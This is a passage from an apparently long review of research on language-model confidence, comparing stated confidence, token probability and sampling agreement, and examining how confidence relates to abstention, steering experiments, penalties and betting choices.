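These results come from one family of small models, and the comparison of all three methods covers only 10 of the 30 combinations. Larger models often give more informative numbers, as the AUROCs above 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash suggest. The finding about metrics is the most likely to carry over to other models, because a score that stays near the average success rate will have a low ECE in a model of any size.

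### Stated confidence and token probability

Ghosh and colleagues did not measure token probability, but *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared it with stated confidence in four older models, including Llama 2 and ChatGPT. Each model wrote "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer, and the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Across eight model-dataset pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.38.

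The researchers then sorted each dataset by token probability, divided it into ten groups and correlated the group averages. Six of the eight correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95, while the other two were 0.12 and 0.48. Differences in difficulty between datasets can't explain the rise, because the researchers sorted each dataset separately. Averaging removed the variation among individual questions and showed a real general trend in most cases. Software that decides whether to trust a single answer can't average across questions, so the lower correlations for individual questions are the relevant ones.

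Ni and colleagues also found that token probability predicted correctness better. With a threshold chosen on separate questions, Llama 2's token probabilities correctly classified 72.5% of its answers as right or wrong, compared with 45.1% for its own labels. But the model got only 29.6% of the questions right, so calling every answer uncertain would have been correct 70.4% of the time. Token probability had a clearer advantage for ChatGPT, correctly classifying 67.4% of answers, compared with 52.5% for the labels and 57.7% for calling every answer uncertain. Kim and Kang showed that the prompt can also affect which of the two methods looks better.

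### How a model produces a stated confidence

A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability could mean that both measure the same internal signal badly, or that they draw on different signals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Gemma 3 27B to find out when the signal behind stated confidence forms and what it contains.

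The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for one of ten confidence labels. A language model processes each token without access to later ones, so nothing it computes at the line break can depend on the request. If a confidence signal exists there, the model computes it without being asked.

The researchers first extracted a direction in the model's activations that separates high confidence from low, then added it to one token at a time. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Adding it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its label, had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token after the line break had no effect. The earlier peak at the line break suggests that the signal forms there and reaches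 the end of the prompt in later layers.

To test whether the activations at the line break hold information about confidence or only other information about the answer, such as its topic, Kumaran and colleagues copied them from one question to another. Copying them from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence in an answer that had originally received high confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the line break must hold information specific to confidence.

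Using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they then blocked particular tokens from attending to others. When the last token couldn't attend to the question or the answer, about 10% of the stated digits changed, the same as in a control test. When the last token couldn't attend to the line break, about 21% changed. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, where it is stored, and then to the stated number.

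These effects are partial, so the number probably doesn't come only from stored confidence. With the original, longer prompt, stopping the last token from reading the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the tokens in between. The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The stored signal contains more information than token probability alone. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. The equivalent correlation, 0.32, is within the range Ni and colleagues found in much older models. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

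Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra 38% as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It explains more of what the model will say, but this doesn't show that the extra part concerns correctness. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so some of the 38% could be a method effect, such as a tendency to sound sure about certain topics. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports such an effect in smaller models, where the tone of the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability.

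In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict whether a model would be accurate and another to predict the confidence it would state. The probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance, respectively, but relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations. They conclude that the model probably keeps the two kinds of information separate. Perpendicular directions don't prove this, because activations along them can still rise and fall together. The result is compatible with the one from Gemma, since a model could compute and store a confidence signal automatically even if that signal were a poor guide to accuracy.

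This evidence suggests that stated confidence and token probability reflect different signals. Token probability comes from the computation that produces the answer, while stated confidence depends largely on a signal that forms once the model has an answer to evaluate, so each can contain information that the other lacks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, each helped predict abstention even when the other was already known.

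### Training one method to see whether another changes

Training offers a more direct test of whether two methods depend on the same internal state. If a model's stated confidence and its choices between questions both depend on one internal estimate of whether its answer is right, then training on stated confidence should also improve the choices, provided it improves that estimate. Such an improvement is good evidence of a shared state. If the choices don't improve, the model may have two separate estimates, but the evidence for this is weak because training may have changed only the last step, in which the model turns its estimate into a number.

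Training can change that last step. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training a model to state its confidence sharpened the late mapping from its internal activations to the number it reported. The test also requires scores from the method that wasn't trained, taken before and after training and not calculated from the trained method. Two studies that seem relevant don't meet this requirement.

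*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) aimed to capture the information from ten sampled answers in a single stated confidence. Before training, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly all its answers top confidence, with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

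The preregistered version used only questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This version failed, and AUROC fell to 0.509. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could fit the training data by almost always stating 95%. A second, exploratory version used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. However, the exploratory model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

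Cacioli reports that the stated number recovered about 77.5% of the sampling signal, based on AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.999. Chance is 0.5, so the stated number achieved (0.774 − 0.5)/(0.999 − 0.5), or 55%, of the sampling signal's improvement over chance. The sampling signal counts correct answers rather than agreement among samples, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores zero despite perfect agreement. Using the reference answers in this way makes an AUROC near 1 almost inevitable. The experiment shows that a model can learn to state a more informative number, but it doesn't test whether that number converges with agreement among samples.

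*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes CalibSFT, a training method that addresses a related problem. Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence, but the model learns only from the numbers it writes, and each update is proportional to the probability of writing that number. Three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so rewards taught them little about low confidence.

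CalibSFT therefore trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels before training with rewards begins. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and a score of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. With Qwen3-8B and one standard reward method, this preparation raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.824 to 0.863 and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. On general questions outside the training domain, AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713.

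Wang and colleagues also report that these benefits transfer to token probability and self-consistency, but they compute both scores from stated confidence. Their token probability comes from the digits of the stated confidence, not from the answer, and their self-consistency score is the average confidence stated by the samples that gave the most common answer. Both scores should therefore improve when stated confidence does, even if nothing else in the model has changed. The transfer would have been evidence of a shared state if they had found it in the probability of the answer's own tokens and the rate of agreement among samples.

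In a side experiment closer to the question, they trained copies of Qwen3-8B, without the later rewards, to state confidence based on different targets. The AUROC on mathematics was 0.719 before training, 0.747 with targets from token probability, 0.735 with the success rate on each question, and 0.797 with CalibSFT's mixed targets. The version trained on agreement among samples reached only 0.577, but it was trained only on right answers and for half as many steps. This comparison shows which targets are useful for training, but not whether the methods already shared a signal.

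### Transfer between numbers and comparisons

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested a method of eliciting confidence that the model had not been trained on. They used two kinds of confidence judgement. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it saw two questions, chose the one it judged it was more likely to get right, and then answered both. The training targets for both came from agreement among sampled answers, so each kind of training gave the model much the same information.

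Training on numeric confidence raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training domains, without significantly changing accuracy. The table shows how well the model compared questions on three benchmarks from outside those domains. The score is the probability that the model chose the question with the higher sampling agreement, so random guessing would score 0.5.

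| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on numbers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training on numbers didn't improve comparisons on any of the three, although training on comparisons showed there was room for improvement. The only exception was that training on numbers raised the medical score from 0.66 to 0.74 when the researchers scored comparisons by which question the model got right. Training on comparisons didn't improve the numbers either.

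Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned the two judgements as separate routines. The lack of transfer fits that conclusion, but it would also occur if training had changed only how the model writes numbers and chooses between questions. The judgements also differ in timing, because the model makes the comparison before it answers either question. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini the best scores in the table, which the researchers take as a sign of partly shared representations. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, joint training improved the confidence numbers but not the comparisons, which averaged 0.66, against 0.69 after training on comparisons alone.

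### Trained confidence can end up tracking consistency

A model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn to give a score that follows something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained each of ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. They then checked whether the predictions followed that probability or output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option, right or wrong.

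The difference matters most for confident mistakes. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its probability of being right is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated samples would also agree almost perfectly.

On science and medical questions about topics left out of training, most models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model greatly overestimated its chances on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training data, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues also found that models learned to track consistency early in training and did so on other datasets too,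 but learned to track accuracy later and only near the training data.

This result is the clearest sign that a trained confidence score can converge with sampling agreement. The convergence is unwelcome, though, because both scores are high when a model repeats the same mistake. The result is also weak evidence about the confidence that ordinary models state in words. Before training, that stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The trained scores came from an added component that reads the model's activations, so the elicitation method changed along with the training.

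## Confidence against the decision to abstain

Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence carries information that isn't in the token probabilities, but the experiments so far don't show what that information is about. Kumaran proposes that it reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. This proposal can be tested by comparing a model's stated confidence in an answer with a decision it makes later about the same answer.

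The model first answers a question. In a second call, whose prompt doesn't mention abstaining, it rates its confidence in that answer with a label or a number. In a third call, it sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains with "I don't know". The design comes from experiments in which a rodent picks a side according to a smell, then decides whether to wait there for a reward or give up.

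Four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They were given short factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten. They abstained on 6% to 83% of the questions, depending on the model and the type of question.

### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran scored each confidence measure twice on the same questions. One AUROC shows how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other shows how well it separates answers the model commits to from answers it withholds. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

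decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

For Gemma 4 on the factual questions, the confidence labels had an AUROC of 0.796 for abstention but only 0.533 for correctness. Token probability had similar AUROCs for both, 0.635 for abstention and 0.663 for correctness.

Across 46 conditions, including a second group of models that do reason, the gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probability. The conditions are not fully independent, because they reuse 24 combinations of model and question set with two confidence formats and two abstention prompts.

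Token probability also had exceptions to its average. On the factual questions, its gap was 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o, both clearly above zero. The labels still had a larger gap than token probability in all eight combinations without reasoning, although the difference was only 0.02 for GPT-4o on factual questions.

The result doesn't depend on one abstention prompt. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions instead of 72%, but the gap for its labels was 0.18, slightly larger than with it.

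The measures agreed only modestly with one another. On the factual questions, the rank correlation between labels and numbers was 0.36 to 0.51, well above the 0.126 that Ghosh and colleagues found in much smaller models. On the science questions, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.46. Labels and token probability correlated at 0.17 to 0.39 across both sets of questions.

### Whether abstention is just a cutoff on confidence

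The gap can be large even if stated confidence reflects only how likely the model is to be correct. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because 30 of the 60% answers are right and 5 of the 90% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than nearly all those Kumaran observed.

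Kumaran raises this rival explanation and tries to rule it out with a residual analysis. For each combination of model and question set, the analysis fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the stated confidence minus this prediction, which is the part that token probability doesn't account for. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model stated 90%, the residual is +20 points.

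What remained of the labels after removing token probability predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse analysis, the residual of token probability predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran argues that stated confidence must contain a component tied to the decision to abstain, because if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness, its residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome.

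But noise would also predict abstention if the model's decision depends on the same noisy estimate. Suppose the evidence gives each question either a 70% or a 60% chance of being right, and the model's estimate is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Its estimate is then 80% or 60% for the first kind of question, and 70% or 50% for the second. If the model abstains below 65%, it abstains exactly when its error is negative. Removing the evidence from the estimate leaves only the error, which predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. A model that only estimates correctness and applies a cutoff can therefore produce a more extreme version of Kumaran's result.

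The analysis therefore rules out the narrower claim that the extra variation in stated confidence arises only when the model turns its estimate into a label. Stated confidence and the decision whether to abstain share something that token probability doesn't capture. The model doesn't see its earlier rating when it decides, so it can't just be applying a cutoff to that rating. The shared part could be a readiness to commit to an answer, or a misjudgement of the answer that recurs each time the model assesses it.

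Kumaran also relies on some residuals having AUROCs below 0.5 for correctness, meaning that answers with lower residuals were more likely to be right. Extra evidence about correctness would have the opposite effect. However, some of this reversal comes from how residuals are calculated. When many answers have the same stated confidence, subtracting the fitted line gives the lowest residuals to the answers with the highest token probability. The clearest case is Gemma 4's numeric confidence on the science questions, which was almost always 100. The AUROC for correctness was 0.504 for the raw scores and 0.215 for the residuals, roughly what you'd get by ranking the answers by token probability in reverse. Confidence labels also cluster, though less than these numeric scores. The same calculation lowers the AUROC for abstention, so the 0.64 is, if anything, too low.

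### Token probability as a stand-in for evidence

The residual analysis also depends on token probability capturing most of the evidence the model has about its answer. This is plausible for the models that don't reason. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than either form of stated confidence in all eight combinations, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. In a regression that used all three scores to predict correctness, the unique contribution of the stated scores was typically about 2% of what the regression explained. A probe trained on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer reached an AUROC of about 0.66 for correctness on the factual questions, the same as token probability. If the model had much better information about correctness at that point, a simple probe couldn't find it.

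Even the best of the three scores, token probability, was weak for Gemma 3 on the factual questions, with an AUROC of only 0.62. Together, the three scores did little to predict which answers were right (a pseudo-R² of 0.035, where 0 means no improvement on the base rate).

A deeper problem with judging evidence by how well it predicts correctness is that evidence can mislead. Suppose a model has learned a popular false story about who invented some device. The story may make its answer look well supported whenever the model evaluates it, which would raise the model's stated confidence and lead it to answer rather than abstain. Across many questions, misleading support of this kind would predict the decision but not correctness, as the residual does, even though the model would be judging correctness each time. Kumaran controlled for the difficulty of each factual question, using GPT-4o's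 success rate over 20 runs, and the results changed little, but controlling for difficulty doesn't remove the effect of false beliefs.

How much of the relation remains after removing token probability also varies widely. On the factual questions, the removal barely affected how well Gemma 4's labels predicted abstention (0.796 to 0.768), but it eliminated most of the relation for GPT-4o's labels (0.707 to 0.536). GPT-4o's numeric confidence kept about half of its advantage over chance, so the amount that remains depends on the format even within one model.

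The stand-in mostly fails in reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned on, using four question sets with accuracy ranging from 7% to 94%. The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of them. For Qwen on the science questions, the AUROCs were about 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability.

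As described earlier, a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before it writes it. For the two easier sets, Kumaran cut the trace off at 95% of its length and asked for an answer there, but the leading option typically already had a probability above 0.99. Controlling for correctness and this token probability therefore removed very little, which makes it less impressive that stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention.

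One of the reasoning results also looks more like good judgement than a flaw. On the science questions, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention. We'd expect this gap of 0.19 if the model's confidence tracked correctness fairly well and it consistently abstained when its confidence was low.

### Changing the decision from the inside

Correlations can't show whether confidence causes abstention. Kumaran and colleagues tried to change confidence directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, released in March 2026 and since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They first gave models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

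GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token probability from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant text, or the question's topic and wording, with an effect about ten times as large as any of the others. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. The transition around that point was gradual, and the curve implies that the model would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence.

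The researchers then used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs. They built the pattern from the difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

This is strong control over behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs because of how they defined confidence. They ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to abstain, so a pattern built from that difference will push the model towards answering almost by definition. In a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, they then attributed 67% of the change in abstention to a shift in the same difference. Since the model chooses the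 option with the highest probability, that difference is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

The steering doesn't seem to have acted on a very good estimate of correctness. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the answers Gemma gave when it abstained most.

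Kumaran's later experiment in Gemma 4 avoids part of this problem. Kumaran derived a steering pattern from activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, recorded before any prompt mentioned abstention. He removed the component that this pattern shared with a similar one for token probability, then added the remainder to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt. On 200 new questions, steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained even without steering. The token-probability pattern, with the shared component removed, also changed how often the model abstained.

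This is the best evidence that stated confidence and abstention draw on a common internal signal that is partly separate from token probability. It comes from only one model, because the two patterns were too similar to tell apart in Gemma 3. It also doesn't establish what the signal represents, since steering would change the decision whether the signal was a flawed estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit.

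The probe results are more striking but easier to over-interpret. A probe on Gemma 4's activations right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. Kumaran concludes that the model's internal state already reflects whether it is ready to commit to its answer before anyone offers it the choice.

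That may be so, but we should expect the decision to be easier to predict whatever the signal is. The model produces the decision from the question and the answer, with no randomness in its output, while whether the answer is right depends on facts the model may not have. Similarly, you could predict a person's bets from their beliefs much better than you could predict who will win. A control probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68 for the decision, and Kumaran takes this as a sign that the signal forms after the model answers. However, the control point came before the list of options, so some of the signal may have formed as the model read them.

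### Abstention under changing penalties

GPT-4o applied its 77% cutoff without being given any payoffs. A model that uses confidence sensibly should also move its cutoff when the penalty for a mistake changes. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with the scoring rule described earlier, raising the penalty until the best cutoff was 99%.

They tested models including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose. The models were mostly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam but kept answering almost every question. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

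Wang and colleagues count it against the models that both their stated confidence and their abstention rate stay flat as the penalty for a mistake rises, but only the flat abstention rate is a failure. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty, so a model's estimate of that chance should stay the same. If its stated confidence fell from 80% to 30% when the penalty rose, it would be a worse measure of what the model knows.

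This is compatible with Kumaran's finding, because stated confidence can predict which answers a model is more likely to withhold even if the model hardly changes how many it withholds. Wording does change that number. Kumaran's models abstained on up to 83% of questions after a mild verbal warning with no points at stake, while Wang's models answered nearly everything under severe penalties.

Stating the cutoff can also work better than leaving the model to derive it. In the last phase of the March study, the prompt told models to silently judge their chance of being right and to abstain if it was below a stated percentage. The researchers report that the models used confidence to follow this rule. But with the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cutoff reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma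 abstain on every question at a cutoff of 100%. If they had kept the first wording, they would have concluded that Gemma couldn't apply a cutoff.

### A poor signal or a poor decision rule

When wrong answers are penalized, a model can lose points because its confidence is misleading or because it doesn't act on that confidence. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 55 right. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, they should answer only when they are more than 80% confident.

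Model A states 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 20% on the other 50, of which it gets 10 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, but it answers every question, so it scores 55 − 45 × 4 = −125. Model B states 90% on all 100 questions. It follows the rule, which at that confidence means answering every question, and also scores −125.

To tell them apart, the researcher can ignore each model's decisions and apply the correct cutoff to its stated confidence. The researcher can then recalibrate that confidence and apply the cutoff again.

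| How the researcher decides which answers count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own decisions | −125 | −125 |
| Correct cutoff on stated confidence | 25 | −125 |
| Correct cutoff after recalibration | 25 | 0 |

Model A had a poor decision rule, and replacing the rule recovers 150 points. Model B's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so recalibration lowers it to 55% on every question. The model then abstains on all of them, which stops it from losing points but also from earning any.

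Wang and colleagues carried out the first of these steps. They applied the correct cutoff to the models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and averaged the scores over penalties of 10 or more, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. All ten models in the comparison improved. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, so nearly all of its loss came from its decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from −0.775 to −0.462. More than half of its loss remained even with the correct rule, which suggests a problem with its stated confidence, which averaged 85%.

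They conclude that the models' confidence is often useful but goes unused. These scores don't support that. All ten were still negative under the correct rule, which is worse than the zero a model gets by never answering. GPT-5 nano came close to zero because its stated confidence averaged 51%, so the rule made it abstain on nearly everything. Abstaining that often scores better than answering, but it doesn't require the model to know which of its answers are right.

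Models can also abstain too often. In the March study, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it did so on more than half, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. If its underlying answers stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. The excess abstention isn't entirely due to the model, because the prompt wrongly suggested that some questions had no correct option.

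### Stated incentives

Prompts can reward abstention as well as penalize mistakes. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I-CALM*. In their prompt, they asked the model for a confidence score, told it the payoffs and listed five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They also asked for a best guess whenever the model abstained, so that they could check whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

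With one point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and g for abstaining, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + g)/2. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on 14,267 factual questions, before the principles were added:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 0.50 | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 68.8% |
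| 0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward had a clear effect, but the size of the reward hardly mattered. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was spread over much of the scale, so raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.90 should have removed many more answers. Raising the penalty also changed little. With a reward of 0.4, the model withheld 48.1% of its would-be errors at a penalty of 1 and 47.4% at a penalty of 100.

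The principles had a larger effect than the size of the reward, although they don't change the best cutoff. With a reward of 0.4, adding them cut the share of questions answered from 68.9% to 56.4%. How cautious GPT-5 mini is seems to depend on the whole prompt. That can be useful in practice, but it means we can't infer the model's confidence from the payoffs at which it starts to abstain.

Zong and colleagues also checked whether the extra abstentions fell on the right questions. They subtracted the share of right answers that a model withheld from the share of wrong ones, so 0 means that abstention is unrelated to correctness and 1 is perfect. They compared the full prompt with a simple external rule that kept the answers with the highest stated confidence, using a separate prompt and the same number of answers:

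| Model | Own decisions, full prompt | External cutoff on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% over the external rule. Most of the improvement comes from Llama, and GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the rule. Software using GPT-5 mini would therefore do better to collect the model's stated confidence and use it to decide whether to abstain. Llama's decisions seem to contain information about correctness that its stated confidence lacks, although the difference in prompts could account for some of the gap.

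Asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence also changed which questions it answered. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt, the model answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its abstentions were less well targeted (0.30 against 0.44). The prompt asked for the answer before the confidence, so the model couldn't have based its decision on a score it had already written. A model's abstention rate may therefore be quite different when it is also asked for a confidence score.

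## Confidence against bets and other choices with payoffs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that language models often bet against their own forecasts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence that an event would happen. It then received the market's probability for the event and bet up to $100 of imaginary money, with instructions to follow its own beliefs.

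The best bet depends on both numbers. If a model believes an event has a 70% chance and the market implies 40%, a bet on "yes" is cheap. A model that wants the highest average winnings should stake all $100 on it. A model that wants to maximise the logarithm of its wealth, which makes large losses especially bad, should stake the share

(p − m)/(1 − m),

where p is its belief and m is the market's probability. Here that is 0.30/0.60, or $50.

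Each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' stakes were further from the best bet than a stake of zero would have been. The bets were still fairly reliable, since each model chose the same side under both goals around 90% of the time. Every model except Gemma 2 9B also showed the basic skill of betting on the right side when the market mispriced a fair coin.

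One possible justification is that the market's probability is evidence the models didn't have when they gave their confidence. A forecaster who believes 70% and learns that the market implies 40% might reasonably move to 50%. The best stake would then be smaller, but "yes" would still be underpriced. The model should switch sides only if it moves almost all the way to the market's probability, where small errors determine which side it picks.

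Misunderstanding the bet could distort the results more. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market implies 10%. "Yes" is the better bet even though the event probably won't happen, but a model that always bets on the more likely outcome will choose "no". The coin toss can't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A researcher could check for it by counting only the questions where the more likely outcome is also the better bet.

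Pal and colleagues also ran two tests without payoffs. In one, models could search for a reliable answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Models generally searched and backed down more when their confidence was low, but for most of them the relation was moderate at best. Averaged over the tests, sampling agreement matched behaviour better than stated confidence did (0.614 against 0.361, where 1 is perfect). No test used both methods, so this doesn't show that sampling is the better measure.

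Pal and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may arise because the confidence scores miss the belief that drives the model's choices, or because the model has no stable belief to measure. They think both explanations are partly true.

### Two tests of a stated belief

To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how a model would choose if its stated probability were its real belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* derives two requirements that hold whatever the model's goals are, as long as it pursues them with some consistency.

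A model's stated belief should contain all the information about the outcome that its action reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the stated chance is perfectly calibrated. But the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The diagnosis separates patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 17% risk, so the model used information that was missing from its stated 30%.

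The model's choices should also move in order with its stated belief. With only two actions, this means that the model should diagnose a disease more often as its stated probability rises. The researchers also let models defer, so they needed a more general rule. Let d be how much more valuable an action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let q(p) be how often the model chooses it at stated probability p. Then the sum over actions,

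Σ q(p) × d,

should never fall as p rises. The researchers don't know the values of d, so they sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and look for any values that make the sum rise from each group to the next. For example, d might be 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.6 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If the model rules out the disease in 80% of one group and defers in 20%, the sum is 0.12. If it rules out 50%, defers on 40% and diagnoses 10% in the next group, the sum rises to 0.34.

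They applied both tests to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged patients with possible heart disease or diabetes and simulated children with fever or unexplained crying, which gave 16 combinations of model and dataset. All 16 failed the first test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. The exception was heart disease, where the reduction for DeepSeek-R1 was 22%.

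The conclusion that all 16 combinations failed comes from a statistical estimate of shared information, and the prediction results are more mixed. Adding the action clearly improved predictions in only eight combinations, and it made them worse in one, DeepSeek-R1 on crying children.

Random error in the stated number is enough to cause a failure, so a failure also doesn't show that the model has two different beliefs. Suppose a model believes that some patients have a 20% risk and others 40%, but random error makes it sometimes state 30% for patients of either kind. If it diagnoses the disease whenever its belief is above 30%, then among the patients given 30%, it will diagnose only those with the higher risk, even though the number and the diagnosis come from the same belief.

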